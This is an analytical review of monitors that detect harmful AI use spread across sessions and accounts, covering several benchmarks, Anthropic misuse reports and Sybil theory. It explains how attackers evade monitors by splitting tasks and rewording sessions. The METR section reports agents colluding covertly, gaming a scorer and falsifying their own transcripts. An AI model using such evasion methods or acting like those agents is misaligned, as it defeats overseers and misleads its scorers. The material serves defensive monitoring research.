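The alarm goes off when the session risk reaches 0.20. If three actions in a row each exceed the baseline by 0.4, the session risk rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.175 and then 0.23, so the third action triggers the alarm. Because the score is a moving average, it does not rise just because a session is long. An update takes about a quarter of a millisecond, far less than a call to a language model. An attack that begins with the first action raises the baseline, which makes the attack harder to detect. Chitan leaves such attacks to the stateless monitor.

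The design also includes a summary of the session's behavior. Each action becomes a list of 21 numbers, v, and the program updates the summary c with

new c = 0.35 × v + 0.65 × old c

It measures how far each action departs from the summary as one minus the cosine similarity between v and the old c. In principle, a sudden change in behavior would add to the session risk, but this part had a weight of zero in the tests because the lists depended on keywords, which put almost any two different actions as far apart as possible. The published results therefore concern only the moving average.

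Chitan tested the system on 40 harmful and 40 harmless sessions of six or seven actions each. The stateless monitor alone caught all 40 attacks but blocked 2 harmless sessions. With Session Risk Memory, the system also caught all 40 attacks and blocked no harmless sessions, but it took an average of 4.45 actions to detect an attack instead of 4.05.

These results are very weak evidence about the value of memory. The stateless monitor missed no attacks, so the test contained none that needed memory to detect. The whole improvement comes from two sessions, and a system that wrongly blocked 5% of harmless sessions would still have about a 13% chance of blocking none in 40. The baseline used three actions, which left only three or four for the score to build up, so the test also doesn't measure how the score responds to a long, slow attack.

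According to the paper, the system blocks a session if either the stateless monitor or the session risk triggers a block. Under this rule, adding the session risk can't remove a false alarm or delay a detection, yet the paper reports both effects. The figures presumably describe the session risk alone.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that records the most sensitive data an agent has accessed and the most powerful kind of tool it has used. Neither value can fall during a run, however many harmless actions the agent takes. The monitor assigns a risk level based on these two values and whether the latest action is reversible. A matrix P, estimated from past runs, gives the probabilities of moving between levels, and the chance of a violation within h steps is an entry of Pʰ.

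In 72 test runs, this monitor caught 94.7% of violations with an 11.8% false positive rate. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% with a 38.2% false positive rate. But the monitor also uses the type of task the agent is doing, which strongly predicts violations in this data. Of 200 runs involving data handling or research and communication, 180 ended in a violation, compared with 6 of 157 technical runs. Flagging every run of the first two types and no technical runs would catch 97% of violations with a 12% false positive rate. The comparison therefore can't show that tracking the agent's actions improved detection beyond using the task type alone. The labels were also easier to predict because they came from much the same rules as the monitor's state.

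### When a new session begins

None of these monitors carries information from one session to the next. Session Risk Memory keeps a separate score and baseline for each session, and a sequential monitor reads only the current conversation. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that splitting the steps of an attack across sessions removes the shared history that such monitors rely on. Brown and colleagues argue that splitting the steps across accounts has the same effect.

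DecompBench already tests this harder case. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every step to imitate attackers who use a different account for each one, and they cite a 2025 espionage campaign as evidence that real attackers divide their work. A monitor that follows only one session would receive each step as the start of a new conversation, so it would have no more information than the guard models that labeled about 97% of the steps benign.

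## Real campaigns spread over sessions and accounts

The espionage campaign that Kothamasu and colleagues cite is the best-known case of attackers splitting real intrusions across an AI agent's sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the group is Chinese and state-sponsored. It confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

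### An intrusion in small tasks

The operators built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, gave the tasks to separate instances of Claude and collected the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances carried out their parts while the operators lied to them about the overall purpose.

The operators' software also tracked each attack's progress across sessions, and Claude wrote files recording the systems and passwords it had found. The attackers could therefore resume a campaign after an interruption without reconstructing what had happened. A session-based monitor loses this history between sessions.

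Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, at perhaps four to six points per intrusion campaign. In one example, two to six hours of work by Claude needed only five to twenty minutes of human attention.

The "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected the error a day later. During the ten-day investigation, the company notified victims and authorities and banned accounts as it identified them, so the first alarm evidently did not reveal every account.

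Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It also began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early and developing new ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. It published no test results for these changes.

It also did not publish the number of accounts, the time between the first request and the alarm, or whether the alarm came from one session, one account or several accounts together. Dividing the work did not hide the campaign permanently, but without these details it is unclear how much it delayed detection.

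A later analysis suggests that counting this attacker's techniques would have understated the risk it posed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity with a standard catalog of attack techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as numerous medium-risk actors, but Anthropic's own method gave it the highest possible risk score, 100. The most dangerous actors stood out because they had built software around the model to run one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

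### Doubts about the evidence

Several security experts questioned the 2025 report. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses and file names, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Beaumont added that the techniques were all standard and that existing tools can detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defense agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene or how reliable the AI's work was.

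Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. His statement answers the complaint that defenders received nothing, but the public still cannot check Anthropic's account.

Klein also said the attacks were only partly autonomous. People had built the software that ran them, which was the hardest part, and they reviewed Claude's findings before it went on to the next stage. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

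In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. The article also questions the value of the automation, since so few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

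The company attributed the campaign to China because of its targets and its similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and seem to have paused for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored group would more likely have used a private model than a closely watched American one, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed. If Saade is right, the campaign is weak evidence of how long a group trying to stay hidden could have continued.

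These critics question how autonomous and how new the campaign was, and whether it was Chinese. None disputes that the operators split the work into harmless-looking tasks, but the evidence for that also comes from the company's own logs, which nobody outside the company has publicly examined.

### Sixteen million exchanges

The largest known networks of accounts served a different purpose, distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

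That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Over two months, it would come to 11 a day, which a programmer can exceed in an hour. But the volume varied widely between companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average.

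The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, combining splitting with dilution. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A single request of this kind can look entirely harmless. What gave the campaigns away, according to Anthropic, was that variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Several other signals helped to link the accounts:

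- Accounts shared payment methods.
- They sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.
- Their internet addresses and other technical infrastructure were related.
- The metadata of their requests, meaning the technical information sent along with the text, pointed to the same people.
- Other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

Some evidence also showed who was behind a group of accounts. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

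Most of these signals are weak on their own. Colleagues in one office may share an internet address, a company credit card and working hours. A monitor that linked accounts on one such signal would group many innocent people together, so it needs several signals that match. The signals also depend on the attacker reusing something across accounts. Moonshot's accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognize as one operation.

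### The networks in September 2026

Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies. In the largest, operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026, about nine times the total for all three companies in the February disclosure.

The report gives enough detail about four campaigns to calculate how busy an average account was.

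| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu, one extraction program | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

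A usage limit on each account might have stopped Alibaba's accounts, but it would also have stopped customers whose agents work all day. It would not have affected accounts with six exchanges a day, which is light use even for a person. The company still found those accounts, so low activity per account does not by itself protect a large network.

Bans did not end the campaigns. One of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and after those accounts were banned, the traffic quickly moved to the other pool. DeepSeek's campaign accounted for about 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure and more than 12.1 million over 14 days in July. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since a company can count only the exchanges it has linked to a campaign.

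Some accounts in the Alibaba pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. One Moonshot customer, who was analyzing surveillance footage of a single tracked person, believed Moonshot's model was doing the work. An account in such a network does not represent one actor, so a monitor that adds up evidence by account can combine requests from unrelated actors. The monitor has to separate the actors within an account as well as link the accounts that belong together.

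Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. This should make it harder for the organization to continue after a ban, but it delays action while investigators collect evidence.

All these counts come from a company that competes with the ones it accuses. The February post also cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. In the same week as the September report, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, also accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies' accusation supports the general charge more than any particular count.

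### Why one actor can pose as many

A company could try to prevent such networks by ensuring that every account belongs to a different person. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large system unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. In a Sybil attack, a single actor poses as many participants.

Douceur's model is deliberately simple. Participants communicate only by messages, and nobody can see who is behind a name. Two participants can then prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. The system might, for example, send every newcomer a random number y and ask for two values x and z such that

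the last n bits of hash(x | y | z) are all zero

The bars mean that the values are joined end to end. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random, so a newcomer can solve the puzzle only by trying many values. Each additional bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes only one calculation.

The puzzle limits an actor to a number of identities proportional to the actor's computing power. Suppose the slowest phone the system must admit needs one minute to solve a puzzle. An attacker with 10,000 times the phone's computing power can solve 10,000 puzzles in that minute and receive 10,000 identities. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pose as ρ participants, rounded down.

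Even this limit holds only if the system tests everyone at the same time. If newcomers can take the test whenever they like, the slow phone can solve one puzzle after another and collect 1,440 identities a day. Online services let people sign up at any time, so the limit does not hold for them.

Existing members could instead vouch for new ones. But if a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who already holds q identities can vouch for as many more as they like. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can present a different name to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 50, the attacker can get 1,000/50 = 20 identities accepted.

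A system without a central authority could prevent unlimited false identities only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else simultaneously, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

An AI company controls its own accounts but doesn't know who is behind them, so it isn't an authority in Douceur's sense. It relies on banks, email providers, telephone companies and governments to vouch for its users. A bank confirms that a card can pay, but doesn't confirm that its holder has only one card or one account with the AI company. Douceur warns that designers should be aware when their systems rely on outside bodies, because an unrelated change to the mechanism they rely on can remove the protection.

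The theorem concerns proof that two identities belong to different actors. A monitor looks for evidence that they belong to the same actor, which a shared payment card can still provide. But if two accounts have nothing visible in common, the monitor can't conclude that they belong to different actors.

### Checking who is behind an account

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a trusted authority must give each person exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check, and must find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Both tasks are expensive for a service with millions of users.

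AI companies can spare most customers from identity checks by verifying only some accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the categories that fraudsters exploited most often. By September, its systems could also require proof of identity from users who showed signs of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed the check. But an account that raises no suspicion never faces this later check, so it depends on the monitor whose gaps it should fill.

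Identity checks at sign-up also don't stop attackers who use stolen access. Anthropic describes one political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. Members of an extortion group used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks, partly to attack others. The accounts belonged to real customers who would have passed any identity check, and the attackers' activity appeared under those customers' names. The useful sign for a monitor in such cases is a change in how the account is used.

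Criminals also acquire verified identities. One Russian-speaking group collected verified accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and took over sessions in which victims had completed an identity check. The case shows that a supply of verified accounts exists, but not how well an AI company's verification works, because other companies ran these checks.

Banned users also return under new names. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities.

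Verification is still useful if it makes identities expensive. As with Dharmapurikar and Paxson's network hardware, the protection depends on what each additional identity costs the attacker. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10 and lasts for 670 exchanges before a ban. Each exchange then adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of the campaign. If better checks raise the price to $100 and faster detection cuts the account's life to 67 exchanges, the added cost is about $1.50 per exchange, a hundred times as much. That could make a distillation campaign too expensive, since it needs millions of exchanges, but it would hardly deter a spy who needs a few hundred.

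### Sharing indicators between companies

Some campaigns use models from several AI companies at once. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used another American company's best model to solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers.

In another case from the September report, a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks, while models from other providers suggested replies for paid workers, rated faces and produced pictures. No single exchange with Claude revealed the deception, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service. Anthropic informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

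Such sharing helped with attribution in the February cases, where Anthropic relied partly on confirmation from partners that had observed the same actors. Anthropic also passed technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In Javed and Paxson's password study, many of the attacking machines appeared at several sites, which suggests why sharing can work.

Sharing also helps with part of the Sybil problem. A company that cannot tell who holds an account may still learn from another company that the account's card or address belongs to a known network. But companies would also share mistaken links, which could lock an innocent customer out of several services at once.

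Indicators lose their value when attackers can easily replace them. In the September report, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware and to rebuild the malware when they did, so a shared list of file traces would soon have been out of date. Payment details and working habits may last longer, but they are harder to share because they reveal more about the customers. Publishing indicators, as Beaumont wanted, would help more defenders but would also show attackers what to change.

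### Agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI carried out a joint attack that no person had asked for. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' messages and reasoning.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there within five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's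 scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

The agents divided their work extensively. One sent hundreds of assignments to others and wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Others specialized in particular parts of the attack. Agents that had almost used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but might help the other agents.

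According to METR, the agents divided the work to save effort, avoid conflicts and learn things no single agent could. METR does not report any agent splitting a task so that each part would look harmless to a monitor. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can organize a divided campaign on their own, but not that they do so to avoid detection.

The agents did try to deceive automated checks in other ways. In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agent showed clear interest in falsifying the record of its own actions, and about 7% contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. The agents wanted to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They also often reasoned about getting past security checks that blocked their next step, but very rarely about hiding from people.

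A monitor could have found signs of trouble without linking the agents. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then continued. OpenAI had switched off its cyber-misuse classifiers during the tests, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions.

Linking the agents would have been fairly easy too, because they kept their shared plan on one message board. The board's first organizer passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. When a technical fault reset an agent to an earlier state, the messages it had left for others remained. A defender who watched the board could have followed the whole campaign without comparing 1,200 transcripts.

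An earlier group of agents had used the same store to communicate in June. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of it caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI switched to an empty store on July 6, but by July 8 new agents had rediscovered the method. The switch had removed the old messages, but agents could still communicate through the store and were still inclined to do so.

METR's conclusions about concealment are tentative. Three investigators had six days on site to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Their searches could have missed a few serious cases. If the agents in the transcripts had split a task to make each part look innocent, its purpose might also have been hard to recognize from any one transcript.

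### Only the campaigns that someone noticed

Every case so far is one that a company detected and chose to disclose. The June 2026 analysis covers only the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. These cases can't be used to estimate a monitor's recall, because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

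The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. Sustained activity exposed the espionage group, repetition exposed the distillation networks, and an overloaded server exposed the first group of OpenAI's agents. A campaign of a few dozen requests would produce none of these signs. Similarly, shared payment methods are listed as useful signals because some operators reused them. More careful operators may have used a different one for each account and may not appear in any report. To measure recall, a tester has to plant a known number of divided attacks among harmless traffic and count how many the monitor finds.

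## Detectors that keep a record for each user

A planted attack is a useful test of a monitor only if the attack works. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) therefore first measured how often a harmful task succeeds when one user divides it among several sessions, then tested detectors on the results.

The experiment used two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, which experts had divided into steps. Each of nine models received the steps in three ways: all in one request, one by one in a single conversation, and each in a new session. Each new session included any earlier results the step needed, but none of the earlier conversation. With 20 runs for each combination of model, goal and method, there were 1,080 runs in total.

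On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when made in a single request, 26% when spread over several turns and 37.4% when spread across separate sessions. The steps were the same each time, so the last increase is what the attacker gains from the agent starting each step with an empty context. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures. Other attacks failed because an agent lacked something from an earlier step, so dividing a task also has a disadvantage for the attacker.

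Results varied widely between the models included in the average. Dividing the steps had little effect on the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no phishing page, no phishing email and none of the weapon information in any of the three modes.

A language model marked each run against a checklist, and a run counted as a success if it earned at least half the points. Two of the eight phishing points were for the absence of something, and the marking model awarded them to GPT-5.6 Sol in about a fifth of its runs, although there was no page or email to check. Those two points are not enough for a success on their own, but they could lift a weak result over the threshold. The study tested only two goals, so it can't show how large the effect is for harmful tasks in general. Kothamasu and colleagues found a larger effect with 253 tasks.

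### A list of capabilities

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, stores evidence by user ID, so the evidence remains after a session ends. Magnet searches what the agent has produced for the parts of a harmful product and ignores the user's stated intent. Isak and Dressman argue that an attacker can reword a request at will but still needs the parts.

Experts first write a list of capabilities and specify which of them each known attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the agent's output and gives every capability on the list a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if not. Magnet merges these lists into one record for the user:

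record = list 1 OR list 2 OR … OR list n

A capability has a 1 in the record if it had a 1 in at least one session. The alarm goes off when the record contains a chosen share of the capabilities that any one attack requires.

In this invented example, attack X requires capabilities A, B, C and D, attack Y requires C, E and F, and the alarm goes off at 75%.

| Session | Capabilities produced | Record afterwards | Parts of X | Parts of Y |
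|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | None | A | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | C | A, C | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | A | A, C | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | D | A, C, D | 3 of 4 (alarm) | 1 of 3 |

Neither the harmless second session, the repetition in the fourth, nor the time between sessions changes the count. The intrusion detector HOLMES similarly ignored repetition, because it scored only the worst step in each stage of an attack. A single running total could not distinguish a user who produced A three times from one who produced A, C and D.

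The alarm also names the parts it found, which gives an investigator something to check.

### Three detectors on the same cases

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. The harmless cases came from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks. All three detectors used the same language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the same list of attacks.

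The per-session detector judges each session separately. The compressed-history detector searches all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages whose meaning is closest to the listed capabilities, and the language model then gives one verdict on those 20.

The study ranks the detectors by F1, a measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

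| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

The counts in the last two columns and Magnet's precision follow from the published percentages if half of the 336 cases were attacks.

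The two detectors that looked across sessions each found at least 46 more attacks than the per-session detector. Magnet found only five more attacks than the compressed-history detector and raised one fewer false alarm, and these differences could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping a record of each user, but weak evidence that the record should be a list of capabilities.

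Six false alarms in 168 cases is a rate of 3.6%. If 1,000 of a million users were attackers, Magnet would flag 750 of them and about 35,700 innocent users, so about one flagged user in 49 would be an attacker. The false alarm rate for ordinary users may be lower, because some of the "harmless" cases were failed attacks, which a company might want to know about anyway.

### Harmless sessions and repeated ones

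According to the paper's introduction, harmless sessions weaken the compressed-history detector by diluting the evidence, and repeated suspicious material also weakens it. The results support only the claim about repetition.

To test dilution, Isak and Dressman added more and more harmless sessions to the attacks. F1 stayed fairly stable for all three detectors, which they call "relatively invariant" to this noise. This is probably because the compressed history ranks messages instead of averaging them, and a harmless message seldom resembles a listed capability closely enough to reach the top 20. The introduction's argument fits a monitor that averages scores better than one that ranks messages.

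Copies of a suspicious message rank as high as the original and can displace other parts of the attack. In the repetition test, the researchers repeated the messages from one session in each of 100 attacks.

| Times the session's messages appeared | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
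| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Each figure is uncertain by about ±10 percentage points. The compressed history did not get steadily worse with more repetitions. It did better than Magnet at 15 repetitions, but its recall dropped at 20, when copies of a single message can fill all 20 places.

Magnet's recall was lower with copies than without. Its merging rule ignores repetition, so the rule can't have caused the difference. Either the difference is due to chance or the language model read the longer material less accurately.

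A designer could fix the compressed history by removing duplicates before ranking, as Brown and colleagues did in their monitor. The weakness in this version is therefore not a reason to reject compressed histories in general.

### CSTM-Bench

Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench (Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark), the test in which a model that read the complete record lost about half its recall. Each scenario gives an agent one of seven roles, such as customer support or code review, and written rules about what it may and must not do. A monitor reads the messages from all sessions and decides whether the user is trying to make the agent break those rules.

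Of the 54 scenarios, 26 spread an attack over several sessions, and on average about four of 26 messages in these scenarios are harmful. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 are also harmless but look like attacks, for example because two agents receive matching halves of an instruction. They test whether a monitor mistakes ordinary teamwork for a coordinated attack.

In the original version of the attacks, a model that judged each session separately flagged all 26, so a monitor didn't need any memory to find them. Azarafrooz therefore had another language model reword the sessions that the judge had flagged, until the judge accepted them or six attempts had failed. Concrete details that could connect the sessions, such as file paths and web addresses, had to stay. The rewording succeeded for 90 of 113 sessions. In 12 of the 26 attacks, it left no session that the judge would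 flag. (The paper gives this number as 14 in two places, but its results show 12.)

The table gives results for three monitors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separates the reworded attacks that still contained a session the judge would flag from those visible only across sessions.

| Monitor | Original attacks found (of 26) | Reworded, visible in one session (of 14) | Reworded, visible only across sessions (of 12) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, lookalikes (of 14) |
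|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of single sessions | 26 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Reader of the full log | 23 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Store of selected messages | 25 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

### Why the full log was not enough

The full-log reader found 23 of the original attacks but only 13 of the reworded ones, even though the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window.

Part of the loss came from the wording. The rewriter had optimized its text against the judge, but the full-log reader used the same model and accepted many of the same innocent explanations. The log still contained the details that connected the sessions, but the reader gave them too little weight in seven of the 12 attacks that were visible only across sessions.

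The other part came from dilution. In six attacks, the judge still flagged at least one session when it read that session alone. The full-log reader flagged nothing when it read the same session among 20 to 40 others that mostly looked like authorized work. Isak and Dressman expected this effect but did not find it in their own detectors, which never read a whole history at once.

### How the store chooses

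The store keeps messages that are unusual for the agent's role. For each role, language models write examples of permitted and forbidden messages. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program fits a normal distribution to the permitted examples, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then scores every new message x by its distance from them:

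s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

weight = max(0, s(x) − τ)

The covariance matrix makes differences count for more in directions where permitted messages rarely vary. The threshold τ is set so that 90% of the permitted examples fall below it. The detector stores only messages with a nonzero weight, in a buffer with 50 slots.

When the store overflows, the program merges two entries that are similar in meaning. Exact copies would merge first, so repeated messages could not push out other evidence the way they did in Isak and Dressman's compressed history. At the end, the language model reads the stored messages, starting with those with the most weight.

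The store found 19 of the 26 reworded attacks, six more than the full-log reader, but five of those six were still visible in a single session. Of the 12 attacks that required memory across sessions, the store found six and the full-log reader found five. The store helped mainly by removing harmless messages that would have distracted the model. It also raised fewer false alarms on the lookalikes.

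The attack scenarios never tested the limit of 50 places because each contained only 22 to 40 messages, so the filter at the entrance alone determined which messages were kept. An account that has been active for a year could produce thousands of unusual messages, and the program would have to merge most of them. The model also received a different prompt with the store than with the full log, and Azarafrooz does not establish how much of the improvement came from that.

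With only 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall on the reworded attacks is about 54% to 86% for the store and 32% to 68% for the full-log reader. Azarafrooz describes all the figures as directional because the sample is so small. The judge, the rewriter and all three monitors also used Claude models, so the reworded attacks may have evaded the monitors partly because a related model wrote them.

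### Requests or results

Magnet reads only the agent's output, while the monitors in CSTM-Bench read only what the user wrote. Azarafrooz argues for reading requests because information about the user's goal can be lost but not gained between the request and the agent's actions. This argument holds for an ideal reader, but a request's wording can mislead a real language model. The results on the reworded attacks support Isak and Dressman's concern about relying on what the user writes.

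We don't know whether Magnet would have done better, because Isak and Dressman assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, and nobody rewrote the attacks to make the agent's output look harmless. A record of results also omits requests that the agent refused, although a user who keeps asking for forbidden things is worth a closer look. Isak and Dressman recommend also tracking intent as a separate signal, so that an innocent explanation can't cancel the evidence of what the user has obtained.

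### When innocent users collect the parts

Magnet can only find attacks that experts have described in advance. It would miss a new attack, or a known one built from unfamiliar parts, unless the list included enough of those parts. The list covered the kinds of goals used in the tests, so the tests don't measure this weakness. Magnet also keeps one record per user ID, so if an actor split an attack across several accounts, each record would contain only part of it.

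For legitimate users, the greater problem is that a mark never disappears. A web developer may build login forms and write code that sends email, and both are on Magnet's list of capabilities. If ordinary work produces a given capability in a share p of sessions, the probability that a user's record contains it after n sessions is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack has four parts, each of which turns up by chance in one session out of 200, independently of the others. The probability of collecting at least three of them is

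4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

An innocent user's chance of triggering an alarm is about 4% after 50 sessions, 17% after 100 and 96% after 500. Requiring all four parts would lower the 500-session figure only to 71%, and it would delay the alarm until a real attacker had all four. The real list covers several attacks, and each gives an innocent user another way to trigger an alarm.

Isak and Dressman's dilution test added harmless sessions to attacks, so it didn't test innocent users. Testing them would require long histories from people who use an agent every day.

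A designer could give more weight to capabilities that rarely occur in ordinary work. Isak and Dressman suggest unequal weights as future research, though for their checklists and for automatically discovered attacks. The designer could also require evidence that the parts belong together, such as a shared target or a file from one session being used in another. Deleting old marks would also protect long-term users, but it would make the detector vulnerable to harmful actions spaced far apart, a weakness that a permanent record avoids.

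### What providers may keep

A provider can keep a record for each user only if its contracts allow it to store data about that user's activity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage and data extortion campaigns among the misuse the company hopes to detect by retaining data.

The default retention period is 30 days at both Anthropic and OpenAI. For the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with similar exceptions. These logs can contain prompts, answers and the results of safety classifiers.

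Providers can keep material much longer if a classifier has flagged it. For commercial products such as Claude for Work, Anthropic keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. But this exception helps least with a divided attack, because the parts look harmless and are unlikely to be flagged. By the time a later part raises suspicion, the provider may have deleted the text of the earlier ones.

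Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not normally store prompts or answers. The main arrangements in November 2026 were as follows.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | What automated monitoring covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's strongest models, default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Patterns across requests |
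| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored, except where the law or misuse requires it | Live traffic, with classifier results kept |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Can be in the customer's own cloud account | A rolling window of traffic |
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Abuse monitoring logs |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not in the monitoring logs | Each interaction separately |
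| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Patterns across related interactions |

Some data is kept even under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also scan for images of child sexual abuse or make exceptions required by law, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps suspected images for review under zero retention.

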